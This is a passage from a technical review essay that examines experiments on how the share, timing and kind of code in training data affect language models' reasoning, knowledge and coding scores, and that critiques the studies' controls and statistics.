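| 50% | 41.5 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 70% | 38.6 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| 90% | 33.6 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 24.6 |

The averages stay roughly flat up to 50% Python, as described earlier, with no sign of a peak at 25%. The highest score is at 10%, but the scores at 10%, 20% and 40% vary by more than the height of any plausible peak.

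Results on individual tasks are less reassuring than the averages. The text-only HellaSwag score of 27.8 has an unusually wide spread of 4.8, and models trained on two passes through half as much text scored 30.2. Repeated text shouldn't beat fresh text, so a bad run probably lowered the text-only average, and the true drop from no code to 50% code is probably closer to three or four points than to the 1.5 in the table. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HellaSwag score fell with each increase in Python, from 24.7 with none to 20.9 with 50%, and the average without bAbI fell from 22.0 to 20.1. Each mixture seems to have been trained only once, but the steady decline on HellaSwag is hard to attribute to noise.

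Meanwhile, scores rose on tasks that turn structured records into sentences. On WebNLG, one such task, 10% Python raised the score from 4.8 to 9.5. The flat average therefore combines losses on commonsense tests with gains on tasks with structured data, much like the pattern Petty and colleagues found.

The largest gain was on bAbI, where models answer questions about a short story. The study suggests that code teaches models to track state over long stretches of text. But every model trained only on C4, the filtered web text, scored exactly 0.0, even those with 8.7 billion parameters. A model that named any place or person from the story would sometimes be right, so the zeros suggest that these models weren't answering in the expected form at all, and that Python taught the other models the format, among other things.

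The spread across seeds fits an all-or-nothing change. At 40% Python the score is 17.4 ± 9.2, about what four runs scoring around 22 and one scoring zero would give. The scores at 10%, 20% and 30% fit the same pattern. If so, the ± figures are standard deviations, although the study labels them standard errors. Individual runs would then vary less than the label suggests.

The gains mostly disappeared with OSCAR, the web collection that already contains some code. Text-only OSCAR models with 2.8 billion parameters scored 15.5 on bAbI, and adding Python raised their scores to between 15.9 and 17.7. The average over all tasks fell from 19.4 to 17.8 at 50% Python. A little code seems to give most of this benefit, and ordinary web text may already contain enough.

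### Removing code from a mixed collection

A third approach is to remove code from a realistic mixture. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) did this with the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of 22 sources. The study sorted the sources into nine domains, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Pile without each domain in turn, and tested the models on 27 question-answering datasets. The code domain included GitHub, Stack Exchange and a set of mathematics problems, so it covered much more than source files.

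Removing it left 81% of the data and lowered the average score by only 0.1. Removing the largest web crawl left 73% of the data and lowered the average score by 4.8.

The average again combines gains and losses. Without the code domain, scores fell by 5.8 on commonsense questions and 3.1 on questions from the web, but rose by 4.4 on questions that people had altered to make them harder. The commonsense loss is weak evidence that code helps reasoning, because commonsense scores fell whichever domain the team removed. They fell by 3.5 even without social text, which is about 1% of the data. The model trained on the full Pile probably happened to do well on these questions, so much of the 5.8 may be due to chance.

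The design reduces the amount of distinct data along with the code. Petty and colleagues criticize it for not controlling data volume. But Longpre and colleagues list a single training length for models of this size, about 185 billion tokens, so the models may have processed the same number of tokens and differed only in how many were distinct. The domain also contains too much other material to isolate the effect of code. Zhao and colleagues later removed only pure code, from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

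### Developers limited by compute and by text

The fixed-budget design matches the situation of a developer with plenty of text and limited compute. The experiment with 20 tokens per parameter is the more relevant one here, since a developer short of compute won't train a small model on hundreds of tokens per parameter. Its results suggest that 10% code doesn't hurt performance on language tasks and that 50% code lowers scores by a few points on tests like HellaSwag. Neither study gives such a developer a reason to expect more code to improve commonsense reasoning.

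A developer who has run out of good text but still has compute can stop training, train on the same text again, or add code. An added-code experiment compares adding code with stopping. The text-only controls of Petty and colleagues don't much help a developer who has no more text to train on. That developer needs a comparison between code and repeated text, which Petty and colleagues didn't run.

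*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* did run both, in separate experiments with the same model size and the same total of 84 billion tokens. Putting the two sets of results side by side gives the following:

| Distinct text available | Rest of budget | Nine shared tasks | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | Same text again (2 passes) | 42.6 | 30.2 |
| 42 billion tokens | Python | 41.5 | 26.3 |
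| 17 billion tokens | Same text again (5 passes) | 42.6 | 28.5 |
| 17 billion tokens | Python | 36.3 | 19.5 |
| 6 billion tokens | Same text again (14 passes) | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| 8 billion tokens | Python | 33.6 | 14.7 |

Repeating the text was better every time, and the gap widened as text became scarcer. In the last pair, the model that repeated its text did much better despite having less of it. For language tasks, a developer short of text should probably repeat the text they have before adding large amounts of code.

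The study recommends combining the two by doubling the data with code, then making four passes over the result, for eight times as many training tokens. The predicted result, which it did not test, is that this would work as well as eight times as much fresh text. The table gives some reason for doubt, since at 50% Python was already a slightly worse substitute than repetition. However, neither study measured coding ability, and repeating web text won't teach a model to program, so a developer who wants a model that can write code has another reason to include it.

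## Code at different stages of training

A model trained on 30% code throughout has the same overall code share as one trained on 50% code for the first half of training and 10% for the second. Most of the mixtures discussed so far stayed constant, but developers often change theirs partway through, so the overall share doesn't show when a model trained on code.

Aryabumi and colleagues compared four pretraining recipes for a 470-million-parameter model. Two kept the mixture constant for 400 billion tokens, with either no code or 50% code. The other two started with 200 billion tokens of either 50% or 100% code, then switched to 90% text and 10% code. The team kept some code after the switch so that the data wouldn't change too abruptly.

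The code share over the whole run is the average of the two phases' code shares, weighted by length. The paper's appendix lists 200 billion tokens for each phase, so a run that starts with half code has an overall share of (100 + 20) / 400 = 30%, and one that starts with all code has (200 + 20) / 400 = 55%.

| Recipe | Code share, first half | Code share, second half | Code share, whole run | Natural-language reasoning | World knowledge | Coding |
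|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Half code throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 50% | 10% | 30% | 53.0 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| All code, then mostly text | 100% | 10% | 55% | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The 55% depends on what counts as code. A fifth of the all-code phase was markup, and if that isn't counted as code, the share over the whole run falls to 45%.

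### What the order of the data changed

A model that started training on half code did 8.2% better on natural-language reasoning than a model trained only on text, and one that started on all code did 8.8% better. A model trained on half code throughout did 5.7% better than the text-only model, so the first two models were 2.3% and 2.9% ahead of it.

The staged recipes beat training on half code throughout by 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points. These gains are small, given that scores in this study may vary by a point or more between runs and the team trained each recipe once. The gain of about four points over training on text only is more convincing.

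On the open-ended prompts, the model trained on half code throughout and the model trained with all code first each beat the text-only model by 6.6 percentage points (wins minus losses), or 13 prompts out of 200. The standard error of that difference is 6 or 7 points, so this is very weak evidence of a real advantage.

World knowledge shows a clearer effect of order. The model with half code throughout read 200 billion tokens of text and scored 8.1. The model that started with all code read only 180 billion tokens of text, but read them last, and scored 9.5. That is as good as the text-only model, which read 400 billion. Text seems to count for more when it comes late, at least for recalling facts. Starting with half code gave the best score, 9.9, but its lead of 0.4 points over text only could easily be noise. (The paper's text puts this recipe 21% ahead of all code first, but the scores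 differ by only 4%. The 21% is probably meant for half code throughout.)

However, both staged models ended up with about half the coding score of the model trained on half code throughout. The model that started with all code scored 15.5 on coding after the first phase and 4.1 after the second, a drop of almost three quarters, even though a tenth of the later data was code. The ranking of the recipes was similar at 2.8 billion parameters.

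These results are hard to reconcile with a single best code share. The model with 55% code over the whole run did worse at coding than the models with 30% and 50%, so the overall share alone doesn't determine the coding score. The reasoning scores at 0%, 30%, 50% and 55% code are 49.0, 53.0, 51.8 and 53.3. They don't follow a curve with one peak, although the dip at 50% is small enough to be noise. The coding scores follow the share in the second phase much more closely than the share over the whole run.

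The experiment doesn't show that staging itself helps reasoning, because it has no model trained on 30% code throughout for 400 billion tokens to compare with the one that went from 50% to 10%. It also has no model trained on 10% code throughout, so the small amount of code in the second phase may have produced most of the benefit, and the code-heavy start very little. No recipe started with text and added code later.

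### Code in the cooldown

Many developers end pretraining with a cooldown, a short phase with a lower learning rate (the size of each update to the model) and more high-quality data. Aryabumi and colleagues ran a cooldown of 40 billion tokens, a tenth of the main run, on high-quality text, mathematics, code and examples of instructions with answers. They tested it on the recipe whose main run was half code, once with 20% code in the cooldown and once with none.

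Compared with the same model before cooldown, the relative changes were:

| Cooldown | Natural-language reasoning | World knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | no gain | +3.1% | no gain |
| With 20% code | +3.6% | +10.1% | +20% |

In raw scores, the cooldown with code added 1.9 points to reasoning, 1.0 to world knowledge and 1.0 to coding. Three or four more correct answers on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, would account for the whole coding gain. In the open-ended comparison, the model with code in its cooldown beat the original 52.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the model without code in its cooldown, a difference of about eight prompts.

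The team also gave all four recipes the cooldown with 20% code:

| Recipe | Code share, whole run with cooldown | Reasoning, before and after | World knowledge, before and after | Coding, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2% | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 29% | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
| Half code throughout | 47% | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
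| All code, then mostly text | 52% | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

The text-only model gained by far the most in reasoning during cooldown, and most of the advantage of code disappeared. Before cooldown, the recipe that started with half code was four points ahead of text only in reasoning, which is the 8.2% gain reported in the paper's abstract. After cooldown, it was 0.8 points ahead, or 1.5%, and slightly behind on world knowledge. The recipe that started with all code had the best reasoning score before cooldown and the worst after it.

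For a developer who plans a cooldown, the relevant scores are those after it, and they give much less reason to put a lot of code in the main run. The text-only model may have needed only a little code, which the 8 billion tokens at the end supplied. Or the instruction examples may have taught the model how to answer questions, which would help on any question-answering test. The team didn't run the text-only model through a cooldown without code, so we can't tell which is right.

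The coding scores do show how much timing matters. Eight billion tokens of code in the cooldown raised the text-only model's score from 0.4 to 4.4. The model that started with half code had seen fifteen times as much code by the end of its main run, 120 billion tokens, mostly early on, and it scored only 4.8. The cooldown code may also have been of higher quality.

### Raising the share late

If coding ability depends mostly on recent data, developers who want a model that can program should put code late in pretraining, and some do. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a Korean and English model from Naver, describes four stages of pretraining with code shares of 12.0%, 20.1%, 20.0% and 25.2%, while the mathematics share rises from 8.6% to 25.3%. *IronLLM* (2026), on small models for robots and other devices, describes pretraining on 4.2 trillion tokens of mostly web text with a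 little code and mathematics, then on 1 trillion tokens with more of both.

Raising the share of code during training is the opposite of the order that gave Aryabumi and colleagues their best reasoning scores before cooldown. But a rising schedule like Naver's is mild, since code is present from the start and its share only doubles. The cooldown also increases the share of code late in training, from 10% to 20%.

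Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested late introduction more directly for reasoning, although with mathematics and not code. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, they trained a model with 150 million parameters on general mathematical web pages and worked solutions to mathematics problems. They varied how long the model trained on web pages alone before the solutions were added. The solutions always made up 20% of the total tokens, so a later start meant a higher share afterwards.

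| Steps on web pages only (of 10,000) | Share of worked solutions afterwards | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.744 |
| 1,000 | 22.2% | 1.749 |
| 2,000 | 25.0% | 1.754 |
| 3,000 | 28.6% | 1.767 |
| 4,000 | 33.3% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50.0% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100.0% | 2.411 |

Every delay in adding reasoning data made the loss worse, and Huang and colleagues recommend mixing it in from the beginning. The shortest delays had very little effect, though. Waiting until 40% of the way through training raised the loss by 0.027, while waiting until 80% raised it by 0.667.

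The large penalty at the end may come more from concentration than from delay. A model that starts on worked solutions after 8,000 steps trains on nothing else for the rest of the run. In separate runs with a constant mixture, the same team found that a model trained only on worked solutions had a loss of 7.513, compared with 1.608 for one trained on 20%. The pool of solutions was small (277 million tokens), so the first model had gone through each one about 36 times and had started to memorize them. Because the total was fixed, the experiment can't separate the effect of starting late from that of repeating the same documents in a short time.

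The result suggests that saving reasoning data for later in training has no benefit, and that putting all of it in the last stretch is harmful. Its implications for code are limited because the experiment didn't include a moderate increase on top of an early share, which is what Naver did, and it measured loss on mathematics solutions rather than accuracy on natural-language reasoning benchmarks.

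### Varying the share of code in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Ma and colleagues (2023) found that including code at this stage improved coding ability. Later studies have tested whether it also improves reasoning.

The most direct of these is *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI in 2025). They used a language model to pick out the 10,196 conversations that involved code in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then took a random sample of the remaining conversations, excluding mathematics. From these two groups they made three datasets of 10,196 conversations each, with 0%, 50% and 100% code, and fine-tuned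 six pretrained models on each dataset.

The tests were twelve tasks in which the model writes out its reasoning. Four were symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several names or reversing a list. Four were logical, such as working out how two people in a story are related. The other four were school word problems in arithmetic, including GSM8K. The average scores were:

| Model | 0% code | 50% code | 100% code |
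|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

For five of the six models, more code was better all the way to 100%. The exception, Llama-3, scored only 0.3 points higher at 50% than at 100%. The average across the six models shows no sign of diminishing returns. Going from 0% to 50% code added 2.0 points, and going from 50% to 100% added another 3.5, mostly because of Mistral and Gemma.

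The average hides large differences between types of task. In Zhang and colleagues' results for the Llama-1 and Llama-2 models, performance on symbolic puzzles improved steadily as the share of code in the fine-tuning data rose. Logical tasks made most of their gains by 50% code, and arithmetic did best at 0% or 50%. The symbolic puzzles resemble string-handling exercises from an introductory programming course, and they make up a third of the average. With fewer of these puzzles, the best overall share of code would have been lower.

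The team also checked whether the code-tuned models were just writing programs to solve the problems. They looked at questions that the 13-billion-parameter Llama models got right after tuning on code but wrong after tuning on ordinary conversations. The code-tuned models answered 81% of these questions in plain text for Llama-1 and 91% for Llama-2. This is good evidence that code in fine-tuning changes how models reason in words, but the check left out questions that the models got wrong after tuning on code and right after tuning on conversations.

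Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, used larger datasets of 120,000 examples and 14 starting models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared four conditions: no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on text, fine-tuning on code, and fine-tuning on an equal mix of both. The code or mixed version performed best on 64% of natural-language tasks, 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and all code-writing tasks.

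The 64% is only 14 points above chance, because two of the four conditions include code and one of those two would win half the time if all four were equally good. The result for mathematics is much stronger. The team also varied the code share more finely, but only for two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Higher shares generally helped on most tasks, and mathematics was the most sensitive to the ratio.

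Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, varied the kind of code and kept the share at 100%. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on 1,706 Python problems with solutions. A balanced mixture of ten problem types raised all six models' average scores on five question-answering tests, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Mathematics scores improved for four of the models and coding scores for only three. Qwen3-4B lost 6.5 points on coding.

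That improvement is measured against the model before fine-tuning. Without a version tuned on the same amount of text, we can't tell how much came from code and how much from any further training. The improvement also depends partly on two science tests. In a check with one random seed, Yu and colleagues found that all sixty models tuned on a single type of code improved on question answering, but only 45 did when they excluded those two tests.

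More code wasn't always better. One model scored 57.8 on the harder half of ARC after training on 3,412 examples of two types of problem, about three points higher than after training on all 35,974 examples. The team selected cases like this after seeing the results, and only 27 of 198 comparisons met its conditions, so they show only that a small set can give a higher score, not that it usually does.

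### Why the fine-tuning trend doesn't carry over to pretraining

In the Cohere sweep, the all-code model had the worst scores on both reasoning and world knowledge, so the table of six models is not evidence that the best code share in pretraining is close to 100%. The table and the sweep differ in what the code replaces.

Fine-tuning on 100% code leaves out about 10,000 ordinary conversations. Even at 2,000 tokens each, these would total 20 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of the 2 trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama-2. The model also keeps nearly all of the English and the many facts it learned in pretraining, which it would never have been taught from ordinary text if pretraining had been 100% code. In the toy formula from earlier, fine-tuning makes A, the value of text, very small, because a little more text adds almost nothing to a model already trained on trillions of tokens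 of it. The best share of code then moves towards 100%.

The studies also didn't measure recall of facts, which code in pretraining damaged most in the sweep. None of Zhang and colleagues' twelve tasks tests it, so their average wouldn't show whether fine-tuning on code weakened a model's knowledge.

"Code" means something different here too. A ShareGPT conversation about code is often a question and an explanation in English, with a few lines of program in between. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make some code support Windows. A dataset of 10,196 such conversations may be 100% code by the team's definition, but much of it is prose about solving problems. Waheed and colleagues used answers that contained only code, and the advantage on natural-language tasks was modest.

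Fine-tuning seems to bring out abilities a model already has more than it teaches new ones. Waheed and colleagues tuned models on code they had damaged, for example by adding misleading comments or translating it into an invented language. These models often did nearly as well as those tuned on intact code, except at writing code. If the content of the examples hardly matters, the benefit probably comes from something more general, such as a habit of laying out a solution in orderly steps. A model pretrained on little code or reasoning would have fewer abilities for fine-tuning to bring out.

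Pretraining also seems to affect how much a model gains from code in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why Mistral gained 10.3 points and Llama-3 only 1.5. Aryabumi and colleagues put the share of code in pretraining data at 17% for Llama-3 and 4.5% for Llama-2, which gained 3.9 points. Perhaps a model that has already seen plenty of code gains less from more, but two related models are weak evidence, and Mistral hasn't published its pretraining mixture. If models do gain less this way, the best share of code in fine-tuning depends on the share in pretraining and can't be used to estimate the best share for pretraining.

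## Pure code, markup and mixed code and text

Pretraining data classed as code also contains a lot of prose, so any benefit might come from the programs or from the writing around them.

### Markup, forum threads and synthetic Python

Aryabumi and colleagues compared types of code using models trained on no ordinary text. Their baseline was a 470-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of programming files from GitHub. For three other models, they replaced some of those tokens with other data.

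| Replacement | Share of tokens | Natural-language reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup (Markdown, HTML, CSS and similar) | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| Code-adjacent data (GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads, notebooks) | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Synthetic Python | 10% | +9% | +44.9% |

The synthetic Python gave the largest gains from the smallest share. It consists of formally verified programming problems and totals only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through it about six times. The data is proprietary, so no one outside Cohere can repeat the experiment or check how much of the data is code rather than English problem statements.

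These gains start from a low baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on 80% programming files and 20% markup has a raw reasoning score of 44.7. If that is the markup model in the table, the all-code baseline scored about 43.5, the model with code-adjacent data 46.2 and the model with synthetic Python 47.4. The sweep of code shares implies a score nearer 40 for the all-code model, so the two sets of results don't quite agree. A model trained on half code and half text for the same 200 billion tokens scored 52.0. Markup's gain of 2.8% is only about 1.2 points, and scores in this study may vary by at least that much from run to run.

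A model trained only on code would probably gain from almost any English. The team didn't replace 15% of the code with ordinary web pages, so we can't tell whether forum threads and notebooks have a particular benefit or are simply the best available source of English.

They tried only the synthetic Python in the more realistic recipe that starts with half code and then switches to mostly text. It raised reasoning scores by 2%, or about one point, and coding scores by 35%. (The paper's introduction gives 1.9% and 41%.) The evidence on markup and code-adjacent data therefore comes entirely from models trained without ordinary text.

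### Removing only the pure code

In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead started with a realistic data mixture and removed only the pure code.

Their corpus has about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains: web pages, code, mixed code and language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. GitHub files that passed the 60% rule described earlier went into the code domain, and notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and HTML fragments went into the mixed domain. The team excluded comments from the code, but Petty and colleagues had kept them.

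They then trained one model on the full data mixture and another without the code domain, using the same number of tokens for each. Both models' training data included the mixed domain. The models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The main model has 64 experts.

Programming scores fell sharply without pure code, as expected. Most other scores rose. The table shows the relative change from including pure code.

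| Test | Change with pure code |
|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | −2.11% |
| HellaSwag | −2.39% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CMath (school mathematics in Chinese) | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| CollegeMath | −12.48% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |
| Average over mathematics tests | −14.38% |

The team concludes that pure code improves programming but does not improve reasoning in general, and that it competes with difficult mathematics in particular.

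### What the raw scores show

The paper gives no raw scores for the main model. It also doesn't report the code share, so readers can't tell whether these changes came from 5% code or 30%. It doesn't report the number of training tokens either, but the appendix lists 24,000 training steps with 2,048 sequences each. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a common length, the models would have seen about 200 billion tokens, or 2% of the 10-trillion-token corpus. Covering the whole corpus in that many steps would take sequences of about 200,000 tokens.

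The appendix gives raw scores for four smaller models. Two are mixtures of experts, and the layer sizes suggest that the one with 16 experts has around 4 billion parameters. The other two are dense models with 5 billion and 1 billion parameters. In each cell below, the first score is with pure code and the second is without it.

| Model | HellaSwag | ARC, harder half | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
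| 32 experts | 50.2 / 54.3 | 41.0 / 48.8 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| 16 experts | 56.2 / 57.9 | 43.7 / 46.1 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion | 61.6 / 62.8 | 58.3 / 61.0 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion | 47.4 / 48.9 | 28.5 / 36.3 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

(For the 32-expert model, the appendix gives 73.3 and 75.0 for HellaSwag and the scores shown here for PIQA. The columns are probably swapped, since 50% on PIQA is what guessing would give. Code lowers the HellaSwag score either way.)

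The four smaller models also did worse on MATH with code, by 3 to 7 points. On OlympiadBench, the main model's score fell by almost half with code, but all four smaller models did slightly better with it. Minerva-Math has the largest loss in the main results, but two of the smaller models did better on it with code and two did worse. Scores on Minerva-Math are so low that a few answers change them a lot. The 32-expert model got 27 of 272 questions right with code (9.9%) and 37 without (13.6%), a relative loss of 27%.

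Averaged over the mathematics tests in the appendix, pure code cost these models between about one and two points, or 3% to 6%. That is much less than the 14.38% reported for the main model. (Some of the appendix's own averages are identical for the 32-expert and 16-expert models even though the individual scores differ, so averaging the individual scores is safer.)

For natural-language reasoning, HellaSwag and ARC matter more than competition mathematics. Every model did worse on HellaSwag and on the harder half of ARC when its training data included pure code. The ARC scores are all multiples of 1/295, so the test apparently had 295 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Two of the four ARC gaps are smaller than that, and the other two are 7.8 points each, or 23 questions. Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs, but all eight comparisons favor the model without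 code, which is unlikely to be luck.

The study is fairly good evidence that adding pure code at a fixed budget slightly lowers scores on commonsense and science questions, but weaker evidence that the code itself causes the drop.

### What took the place of the code

When Zhao and colleagues removed code, they scaled up every other domain by a factor of 1/(1 − m), where m was the code share. The model without code therefore trained on 11% more mathematics than the full model at a code share of 10%, and 43% more at 30%. This extra data would be expected to improve its mathematics performance. The team acknowledges this in the appendix, attributing the loss in mathematics performance to code taking budget from mathematical data.

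The mixed domain also grew along with everything else, although the paper describes it as held fixed. The model without pure code was therefore trained on more notebooks and forum answers.

In a second experiment, the team removed the mathematics domain and kept the code. In the main model, including mathematics lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.94%, slightly more than the 2.39% for code. Removing either one also raised scores in the smaller models. At 5 billion parameters, the HellaSwag score rose from 61.6 to 62.8 without pure code and to 63.0 without mathematics. At 1 billion, the score on the harder half of ARC rose from 28.5 to 36.3 without pure code and to 34.2 without mathematics.

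Commonsense scores therefore seem to fall when any specialized data replaces general text, and code lowers them about as much as mathematics does. Similarly, in the experiments that replaced web text with Python, HellaSwag scores drifted down as the Python share rose.

The comparison can't show what share of pure code is best, because it tests only zero and one unknown share. If the score has a single peak, a lower score at the unknown share than at zero means only that the best share is below the unknown one. For example, if the best share were 10%, a model trained on 30% code could still score lower than one trained on none.

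### Does the definition of code explain the disagreement?

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the gains Aryabumi and colleagues found came partly from text counted as code, such as the prose in markup pages.

Some evidence suggests that mixed code and text helps reasoning more than pure code does. In the all-code experiments, forum threads and notebooks improved reasoning more than the programming files they replaced. The studies whose code was closest to pure programs also found little or no general gain. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, average scores stayed flat as Python rose to 50% of the training data, and Petty and colleagues found no significant average gain over a large set of tasks.

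Other Cohere results fit this explanation less well. If the prose in markup files were responsible, markup should have helped most, since it had the largest share of tokens, but it had the smallest effect of the three replacements. That may be because Cohere's markup also includes YAML and JSON, which mostly hold settings and data and make up about a fifth of its documents. The synthetic Python had the largest effect, but only Cohere can say whether it includes English problem statements or only verified functions. If each function comes with a problem statement, it is mixed data and supports Zhao and colleagues. If it is only functions, it is pure code by any definition, and it improved reasoning more than the mixed data did.

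Differences in the baselines may matter more. The Cohere team removed all of GitHub and Stack Exchange from its text, so its text-only model was trained on almost no structured material. That model, which was much smaller than Zhao and colleagues', scored 0.4 on coding. Zhao and colleagues' model without pure code was still trained on the whole mixed domain, and at 5 billion parameters it solved 25% of HumanEval, down from 49% with pure code. The Cohere team therefore measured the effect of adding code to a mixture with almost none, while Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding pure code to a mixture that already contained a lot of code in other forms. If code has diminishing returns, the first effect could be positive and the second negative.

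The two studies also barely overlap on mathematics. The Cohere paper tests it only with GSM8K, in an appendix, where the score rose from 2.9% to 4.12% for the model with code in every stage. This 42% gain amounts to about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319.

Determining whether pure code or mixed code and text produced the gains in earlier studies would take four models trained on the same budget: one with neither, one with only pure code, one with only mixed code and text, and one with both. Zhao and colleagues trained only the last two. Their claim that the mixed data produced the gains is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it because they never trained a model without that data.

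### Structured mathematics in place of ordinary mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested whether mathematical text that resembles code helps. They trained a small text classifier on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, then used it to pick out the most code-like documents in the mathematics domain. They call these documents cognitive scaffolds. In their example, a solution to a divisibility problem proceeds in labeled steps, each with its own short derivation, and is indented much like a program.

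Replacing part of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, while keeping the mathematics budget the same, raised the average mathematics score by 17.56%. The gains were largest on hard tests, with 23.17% on MATH, 30.05% on CollegeMath and 47.78% on OlympiadBench. Scores fell by 6.29% on GSM8K and 2.00% on CMath, and coding scores fell by about 1%.

This is a better-controlled comparison than removing a whole domain, because the amount of mathematics doesn't change. But the chosen documents differ from the rest in more than structure:

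| Feature | Ordinary mathematics | Chosen documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 531 | 2,821 |
| Average derivation steps | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Symbol density | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Indentation ratio | 0.0006 | 0.54 |

The documents with the code-like layout are more than five times as long, so the gain might come from long worked solutions, whatever their layout. A control group of equally long documents without that layout would have separated the effects of length and layout. The classifier's 97% accuracy doesn't settle this, because it measures how well the classifier distinguishes code from web text, not how well it finds good reasoning.

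The team didn't vary how much of the mathematics they replaced, and they don't claim that replacing more is better. Huang and colleagues give a reason to expect a limit. They built a toy world of 64 entities and 8 relations, in which each fact gives the entity that a relation leads to from a starting entity. Some training examples taught single facts, and others were reasoning traces that chained several facts together. The traces left out some facts that the test chains needed. A mixture of single facts and traces beat either kind alone. With longer chains, a larger share of single facts generally worked better, because each trace used more of the training budget and left less for learning the facts. If the same holds for real mathematics, replacing short documents with much longer ones should stop helping at some point.

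### What the expert routing adds

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside their models for signs of competition between domains. They recorded which experts the router chose while each model worked on mathematics, coding and general questions, and compared the full model with versions trained without code, without mathematics or without the structured mathematics. To measure the difference between two patterns of expert use, P and Q, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

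JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) is the average, over experts drawn from P, of log(P/M). It is zero if the two models use their experts in the same proportions.

Removing code greatly changed the routing of code prompts, and removing mathematics did the same for mathematics prompts. Removing the structured mathematics caused smaller changes across many experts. The team takes this as a sign that structured reasoning data helps without disturbing the model's other skills.

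This is weak evidence. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so comparing expert 12 in one model with expert 12 in another makes sense only if both models started from the same random weights, and perhaps not even then. The team also doesn't report how much routing differs between two models trained on identical data. And we would expect a small change in the data to change routing slightly, whether or not the new data helps reasoning.

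### Structure without programs

If documents that look like code can help, the code may not need to run. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned models on the damaged code described earlier and on programs that a language model had rewritten as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in plain English.

On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as real code or better, while plain English steps describing the same procedure generally did worst. This suggests that the explicit layout of loops and branches matters more than whether the program runs. The team also reports that damaging the structure of code hurts more than damaging its meaning. However, they count pseudocode and flowcharts as structural damage, so the average loss must come mainly from other edits, such as removing spaces.

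The choice of programming language made little difference. Python often led on natural-language tests, and Java and Rust often ranked near the top on mathematics.

In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models train first on abstract structured data and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Starting with the abstract data improved the later training and the models' results on tests of language, code generation and commonsense reasoning. These were small runs, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens. The result contrasts with that of Stern and colleagues, who found that starting with GitHub code never lowered the loss on web text. Abstract data may teach something useful more efficiently than real programs do, but no one has compared the two in the same setup.

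### Documents that influence reasoning answers

All of these experiments train new models on different data. Another approach starts from a finished model and estimates how much each training document affected its answers. The standard tool is the influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f(θ) is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and L(x, θ) is the model's loss on the document. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, estimates how far the parameters would move if the document had slightly more weight. The gradient of f converts this movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive influence means more weight on the document would make the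 answer more likely.

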